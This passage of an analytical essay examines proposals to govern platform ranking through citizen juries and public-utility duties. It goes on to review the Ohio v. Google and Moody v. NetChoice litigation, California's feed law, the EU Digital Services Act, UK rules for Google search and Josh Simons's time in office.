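On the narrower question of how to rank the ads, a monthly mini-public might report that people worry, with reason, about voters seeing only one side. If two campaigns each bid $1 a click in the ad auction, and people click on their own side's ads 4 per cent of the time and on the other side's 1 per cent of the time, ranking by expected revenue shows everyone only the ads they already agree with.

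The regulator then requires Facebook to assemble a larger jury, which hears from engineers, campaigns and researchers. One juror may want voters to see both sides, while another may think a campaign should be free to spend its money on people who want to hear from it.

The jury might decide that a quarter of the political ads each person sees should come from the side whose ads they are less likely to click. If the First Amendment allowed such a rule, Facebook could apply it much as Meta corrected its housing ads, by raising the weaker bid. In this example, the bid would need to rise slightly more than fourfold to win a view. Each 1,000 views would then bring 32.5 clicks and $32.50, down from 40 clicks and $40. The jury could see these figures before deciding, and the regulator could later check the company's data to see whether Facebook had met the target.

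Simons and Ghosh describe the early steps of this sequence but leave the last one open. They want the panels to connect decisions in regulatory agencies with decisions inside the companies, but they do not settle whether Facebook would have to obey a jury, could refuse if it gave reasons, or could simply take note.

The example also depends on the fact that an institution building a machine learning model has to specify what it wants to predict and why. Simons values this because it brings into the open disagreements that a human decision-maker can leave vague. Hu thinks this is the real opportunity, and that Simons elsewhere exaggerates the special danger of algorithms. Her example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of possible child maltreatment to help officials decide which to investigate. Simons contrasts the software with an imagined caseworker who is empathetic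 and well informed. Hu replies that real caseworkers have often treated poor families badly, so the old system deserves as much scrutiny as the software.

Openness has a drawback, which Simons acknowledges in passages that Hu quotes. Machine learning requires people to put their reasons in "technical, quantitative terms" and gives political choices a "veil of scientific authority". If a jury wants voters to hear both sides, somebody has to turn that aim into a number, such as a quarter of views, and this can change what the jury meant.

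### Facebook's votes and Meta's forums

In 2009, after protests over new terms of service, Facebook began letting users vote on policy changes and promised to treat the result as binding if 30 per cent of active users took part. That April, about 665,000 of some 200 million users voted, and roughly three-quarters chose the new terms. Facebook adopted them, although turnout was only about a third of one per cent.

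In June 2012 about 340,000 people voted, and 87 per cent preferred the existing policies to Facebook's new ones. Facebook adopted the new ones anyway, because the result would have been binding only if around 270 million people had voted. In December it proposed a package of changes that included abolishing the votes. Some 670,000 people took part, and 88 per cent opposed the package. Facebook had about a billion users by then, and the result would have been binding only if 300 million had voted, so the company ended the system.

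Facebook chose what went on the ballot and set a threshold that the votes were unlikely to reach. The turnout also suggests that mass voting is a poor way to decide such questions, because few people will study a long policy document to cast one vote among millions. Panels avoid this problem by asking a small number of people to spend several days on the question. Facebook ended the votes easily, which supports the other half of Simons's case, that participation should be a legal duty.

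Meta began holding its own panels, called Community Forums, in 2022. That December, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual-reality spaces. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the forum. In another, in October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups online, questioned experts and answered a survey before and after.

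It is therefore practical for a large and varied group of people to deliberate about a technology company's rules. The forums are much weaker evidence that deliberation can control a company, because Meta chose the subjects and did not bind itself to follow the results. Neither of these two forums dealt with how Facebook ranks news or political advertising.

### Capture

Whoever frames a panel's question, picks its witnesses and explains the technology can steer the panel without privately approaching any member. In the Brookings design, executives share control over the mini-publics' agendas, so Facebook could try to keep subjects that could hurt the company off the agenda. Facebook would also know more than anyone else involved about what a proposed change would do.

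Government is the other danger. Simons does not want state-appointed regulators to control public debate, yet those regulators would call for the larger juries and help set the agendas of the mini-publics. An administration that resented its press coverage could ask a loaded question about misinformation and present the answer as the will of the people.

Selection by lot gives some protection, because lobbyists cannot cultivate jurors before they know who the jurors are, and jurors have no re-election to worry about. Simons and Ghosh would also allow the mini-publics' discussions to be published, and the transparency duty they propose would give outside researchers the means to dispute the company's account. An independent body that set the agenda and chose the witnesses would probably give more protection, but they do not propose one.

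### Authority over everyone else

Simons and Ghosh expect juries to build legitimacy for their decisions. The best argument for this is that a lottery treats citizens as political equals, each fit to govern and each with the same chance of a seat. But if a new jury of 24 sat every month, only 288 of roughly 260 million American adults would serve each year, or about one in 900,000. Everyone else would live with decisions made by people they had not chosen and could not remove.

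One reply is that the panels would govern alongside elected representatives. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* presents participatory and deliberative processes as complements to representative government. If Congress created the panels, limited the subjects they could consider and could overrule them, their authority would come from elected representatives, as a trial jury's does.

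That reply is easier to accept if the panels only advise, but a company can ignore advice. A middle course would require Facebook either to carry out a jury's recommendation or to publish its reasons for refusing, and the regulator could reject bad reasons. This would give the regulator back some of the power that Simons wanted to keep from it, but only over questions that citizens had already answered.

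Scale is another difficulty. *Democracy in Practice* (2026), a report on participatory experiments in American communities, leaves open whether methods that work in cities and states can work nationally. Experience abroad is more encouraging. A paper on citizens' assemblies for platforms from Harvard's Belfer Center points to France on climate policy, Ireland on abortion and South Korea on nuclear power. Each country asked a representative group to consider a contested subject for a fixed period. Ranking systems change constantly, though, so juries would have to return to the same questions repeatedly, and nobody has shown that a national system can do this for years.

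Citizen panels might also get too much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on random selection and deliberation, and calls for more work on how AI may reshape the wider publics on which democracy depends. Simons is less open to this criticism than most advocates of panels because his juries would decide how the wider public receives its news, though most people would still have no more say than before.

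### Objections from the left

Hu accepts Simons's account of infrastructural power but doubts that his remedies are adequate. If the main obstacle to self-government is a profit-driven economy, firewalls, citizens' assemblies and mini-publics may be too weak to overcome it. She thinks Simons understates the problem when he remarks, rather casually, that the main task is to "prioritize democracy over capitalism".

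This objection applies to the advertising example. The jury's rule costs Facebook almost a fifth of its revenue from each view, so the company has a reason to contest the rule, delay it or look for a cheap way around it, however well the jurors deliberate. Heavy penalties could outweigh that reason. Simons and Frankel mention substantial fines as a way to enforce the equality duties, but Simons and Ghosh specify no penalty for a company that disregards a jury.

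To the extent that Simons answers this in the passages Hu quotes, he says that the values a system favours at any given moment matter less than the processes by which people question and revise them. Hu objects that democracy is also an end in itself, and that people need the power to live by the values they settle on as well as the chance to debate them. She seems right. In 2012, Facebook's users debated the company's policies and voted against its changes by a large majority, but the company made them anyway.

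Klikauer's attack, from further left, is less effective. He mocks Simons for discovering monopoly about 160 years after Marx, and for the liberal belief that all will be well once the state regulates capitalism. But he calls the utility proposal "surprisingly good" and offers no alternative to it. He also writes that the companies would no longer be capitalist entities. That goes well beyond what Simons and Ghosh proposed, since Facebook and Google would keep their shareholders and advertising. The Progressive Era's concept of a utility could justify public ownership, among other tools, and a critic who blames the profit motive could fairly ask why Simons does not use it.

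Simons does not present the change as easy. He writes near the end of the book, in a passage Klikauer quotes, that it "will require reforming the administrative state" and a different way of thinking about how governments make policy.

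## Courts, regulators and Simons in office, 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, ten months after the Brookings paper appeared, Ohio asked a court for part of what Simons and Ghosh had wanted from Congress. Dave Yost, the state's Republican attorney general, sued for a declaration that Google's search engine was a common carrier, a public utility or both. No statute classified it as either, so he relied on the common law, the rules judges develop from case to case.

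### Ohio v. Google

In his *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2021), Ohio Attorney General Yost took Google's dominance as a fact and did not ask the court to judge it. Google handled over 88 per cent of Ohio's searches in 2020, and each search helped it improve the next, so rivals were unlikely to catch up. Yost objected to Google using this position to show its own services, such as Google Flights, in prominent boxes above the ordinary results. By his figures, nearly two-thirds of searches in 2020 ended without the user leaving Google's platforms, though this includes people who found their answer on the results page.

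Yost wanted an order that would stop Google from favouring its own services in its rankings and make it offer competitors the same eye-catching formats. This is a much narrower aim than public control over the infrastructure of debate, but it avoids the problem of defining a fair ranking, which Simons and Ghosh left unsolved. Ohio did not have to define one because the standard would be Google's own algorithm with the favouritism removed.

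Google replied that it was unlike a business that carries goods or supplies water for a fee. According to Next TV's *Google to Court*, Google argued that popularity did not make it a utility any more than popularity made Fox News, the New York Times or Walmart utilities.

The trial judge dismissed part of the case in May 2022. The law professor Eric Goldman (2022) quotes the judge's reasons in a hostile commentary, *Is Google's Search Engine a "Common Carrier"?* The judge rejected the public utility claim because Ohio law keeps information services outside the state utility commission's control, and Yost had named no other law under which Ohio regulated Google. He added that if Google search closed, people could type in the address of another search engine, whereas a town would be in serious trouble if its water company shut its pipes. That is true of people who search, but less true of a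 newspaper or a shop, which has to be found wherever its readers or customers look.

The judge let Ohio gather evidence for its common carrier claim, but in August 2025 he rejected that claim too. *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)* (Goldman, 2025) reproduces part of the ruling. The judge found that Google does not carry anything for others, because it compiles a new page of results for each query and an internet provider delivers that page. He also found that Google does not treat all websites alike, since it chooses which pages to index and show.

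Ohio appealed both rulings (Perlman, 2025, *Ohio Appeals Common Carrier, Public Utility Bid For Google*). At the hearing in April 2026, the presiding judge, Andrew King, wondered whether a win for the state would also open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026).

The appeals court ruled for Google on 8 June 2026. In an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), King agreed with the trial judge on both points. King added that, in practice, a court would have no rate to review because searching is free, and any duty not to discriminate would have to govern the content and order of the results.

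King also held that Munn v. Illinois justifies legislation on businesses affected with a public interest, but does not authorise judges to impose a carrier's duties on a new technology without legislation. This does not rule out Simons and Ghosh's proposal, which called for an act of Congress. But King read Munn as a case about natural monopoly, the narrow reading they rejected, and warned that carrier status for search would "trigger" First Amendment scrutiny rather than avoid it. Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, concludes that the legislature King defers to has no real power to act either. That goes too far, because King wrote that concerns about Google's influence might support narrowly tailored laws on transparency or demonstrable harms.

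### Moody v. NetChoice and the free-speech objection

The warning about the First Amendment came from a case about social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts and required them to explain those decisions to users. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, while another upheld Texas's, ruling that moderating content is not speech.

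In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither lower court had examined everything the laws covered, which might include direct messages or Gmail. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why the Texas law would probably fail when applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

Kagan began with a 1974 case in which the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they criticised, because choosing what goes into a paper is a form of expression. The Court later protected the organisers of a Boston parade who did not want to admit a gay and lesbian group, although they let in nearly everyone else. Kagan reasoned that Facebook and YouTube do something similar. They publish long rules about posts they disfavour and write algorithms to enforce them, and in one quarter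 of 2021 Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech. She treated this selection as the platform's own expression, even though users write the posts. Texas wanted to correct the balance of views in that selection, and Kagan held that a government may not do this, however powerful the speaker.

Under one of her precedents, a public utility keeps its right to choose its own speech, so calling Facebook a utility may not settle the matter. In 1986 the Court held that California could not make Pacific Gas & Electric, a public utility, put a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes.

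In a more helpful precedent, the Court upheld Congress's requirement that cable companies reserve channels for local broadcasters, because the rule aimed to keep local broadcasting alive for households without cable. So courts may uphold a duty that protects competition even if it affects what a company shows, but they will probably strike down one that tries to balance opinions.

Democratic governance is the most vulnerable to legal challenge of the four duties that Simons and Ghosh proposed. If a citizen jury decided that a quarter of the political ads people see must come from the other side, and a regulator enforced the decision, the government would be changing the mix of political speech to improve it. It would hardly matter that ordinary citizens had chosen the number. A jury that only advised would carry much less legal risk.

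The duty of non-discrimination is vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge when it applies to news, but fairly secure when it applies to job and housing ads. In Pittsburgh Press (1973), the Supreme Court let a city forbid newspapers to list job ads in separate columns for men and women, although the newspapers argued that the layout was an editorial decision. An algorithm that shows the better-paid job only to men separates ads by sex in much the same way.

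Transparency is probably the duty least open to legal challenge, since the government may require factual disclosures that do not unduly burden speech. But the court that blocked Florida's law thought that explaining millions of moderation decisions a day was too great a burden, and the Supreme Court left that question to the lower courts. Simons and Ghosh asked for summary statistics and a plain account of the system, a far lighter burden. In September 2024, another appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they define categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the law forced companies to take positions on contested political questions, and a regulator who asked Facebook to explain its hate speech model might face the same objection.

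Firewalls between advertising and ranking are harder to judge. They look like ordinary business regulation when they limit which employees may see which data, but less so when they restrict who may make editorial decisions.

### Feeds that follow behaviour

In a footnote, Kagan left open the question of feeds that respond only to how users act online, "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, separately asked whether an algorithm expresses anything if it simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

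California soon tested this with a 2024 law that bars platforms from showing children, without a parent's consent, feeds that rank posts using information about the user. NetChoice, a trade association, failed to get the feed rules blocked. The Ninth Circuit (2025) held that it could not argue the point on behalf of its members, because a court has to look at how each platform's feed works. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued separately and brought evidence about their systems.

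The companies lost the first round on 5 August 2026. Judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, divided each company's system into two stages. First, the platform filters out or demotes posts that break its rules. He accepted that this is expression, because people wrote the rules to condemn certain content. Then prediction models such as p(like) and p(comment) rank the remaining posts. The companies argued that this stage also conveys a message, roughly that the platform thinks you will find these posts interesting. Davila called it a mirror that reflects users' own interests, not the platform's approval of what it shows.

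These models closely resemble p(click), so if Davila is right, governments can regulate much of what Simons and Ghosh wanted them to. But his reasoning is in tension with theirs. They argued that no ranking is neutral and that deciding what to predict is a choice among values, while Davila declined to block the law because, on the evidence so far, he found no editorial judgement in that choice. A persuasive argument that ranking is a political act also makes it sound more like speech. The best reply is probably that a choice can have political effects without being a message. A city that builds a motorway through a poor district has made a value-laden choice, but it has not expressed an opinion in the way a newspaper does.

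The ruling is also provisional, because it decided only whether to block the law while the case continues. It concerns children, and other judges may disagree. A commentary from the think tank AEI objected to an earlier Davila decision in the same dispute, arguing that he read Moody narrowly and took advantage of issues the Supreme Court had set aside. Two months before Davila's latest order, the Ohio appeals court treated Google's results as the company's own expression, although a search engine answers a question the user typed and so arguably follows the user more closely than a feed does.

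The platforms' free-speech argument can also expose them to lawsuits when it succeeds. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. In Anderson v. TikTok (August 2024), a federal appeals court relied on Moody to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it from a lawsuit over a ten-year-old's death.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

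European regulators have imposed several of the duties Simons proposed, without classifying the companies as utilities. The strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Brookings paper lacks such a threshold. Facebook, YouTube and Google Search all exceed the EU's.

These companies must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use, and offer at least one version of each system that does not rely on profiling the user. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including those to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, such as changing how they rank content. Outside auditors check compliance. Approved researchers can ask for internal data to study these risks, under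 detailed procedures that took effect in October 2025. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. None of these breaches concerned how X ranks posts. The Commission had already provisionally found that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get public data. It dealt more directly with ranking in February 2026, when it provisionally found that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommendations, was addictive and broke the law.

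Bits of Freedom, a private digital rights organisation, got a faster result on feeds by suing Meta. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed not based on profiling and to stop switching them back to the personalised one. Meta said it would appeal.

The Act includes most of Simons's transparency duty and gives researchers stronger access than he and Ghosh proposed. It covers public values more loosely. Companies must consider whether their ad systems discriminate, but the Act sets no numerical limit on skew, unlike the American settlement over Meta's housing ads. It also doesn't require a firewall between advertising and ranking.

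It also gives citizens no part in decisions about ranking. Its preamble encourages companies to consult users, affected groups and civil society when they assess risks, and individual users can appeal against the removal of a post. But the company decides which risks are serious and proposes the remedy, and the Commission decides whether that is good enough. Simons wanted citizens to take part because he did not trust executives or officials to settle such questions alone.

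### British rules for Google search

Britain approached search through competition law. Under a 2024 statute, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company with entrenched power "strategic market status" and then write rules for it. The CMA gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers within Google search, but not the separate Gemini assistant.

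In January 2026 the CMA published a first set of proposed rules for consultation. One would require Google to rank results fairly, show the CMA and Google's users that it does so, and run an effective process for complaints from businesses. That rule would also cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. Another would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. The CMA can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking such a rule.

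This is close to what Yost wanted in Ohio, and it rests on the kind of legislation the Ohio judges said he lacked. It also requires a form of non-discrimination and some transparency. But the rule mainly requires fairness to businesses that depend on Google for customers. A newspaper could complain that Google had buried its stories without good reason, but a reader who thought search results gave a poor picture of an election would have little basis for complaint. The CMA consults companies and the public before it imposes a requirement, but no panel of citizens decides what fair ranking means.

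### Letting users switch recommendation off

A rival remedy lets people opt out of algorithmic ranking without changing how it works. Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2026 requiring platforms to ask new and existing users whether their default feed should be algorithmic or show only the accounts they follow (Channel 4 News, *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, 2026). In Britain, about 40 MPs asked the minister Lisa Nandy in September for a chronological option (Peters, *Tonia Antoniazzi backs social media algorithm off switch*, 2026). The remedy takes little effort to implement, needs no official definition of a good feed and gives each person a real choice, which a jury of strangers does not. For Simons's purposes it is incomplete, because people who keep the algorithm gain no say over how it works, and switching it off does not stop it from shaping what other voters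 see. It would also do little for search, where listing web pages by date would be useless.

### Simons in Parliament and government

Simons became the Labour MP for Makerfield, in north-west England, in July 2024. That October the Guardian reported his view that Westminster's reliance on Elon Musk's X was "totally wrong". The complaint fits his idea of infrastructural power, since politicians and journalists depended on a service whose owner could change its ranking at will. But they could use X less without any new law.

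Simons does not appear to have pursued the utility proposal in office, and his government posts gave him little opportunity to do so. From November 2024 he was an unpaid aide to ministers, first in the environment department and then in justice. In September 2025 he became a junior minister in the Cabinet Office, and in January 2026 he also took charge of digital ID, with responsibility for data and digital public services. These jobs concerned the state's own infrastructure, and ministers have to support the government's agreed policy on matters outside their brief. Simons resigned as a minister on 28 February 2026 and left Parliament on 18 May.

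Because of his years at Meta, lawyers questioned Simons under oath in the American litigation over whether social media companies had harmed children. On 25 March 2026, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case for which he had given evidence. Four days later, the Observer published his account of repeatedly warning Meta's leaders, while he worked there, that its technology could be addictive for children.

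The case took a different route from the one Simons had proposed. About twelve ordinary citizens heard evidence about how a platform works and gave a verdict that the company could not ignore, a power none of Meta's own forums had. But they were deciding whether the companies should pay for harm already done to one person, and they had no authority over how a feed should rank the news.
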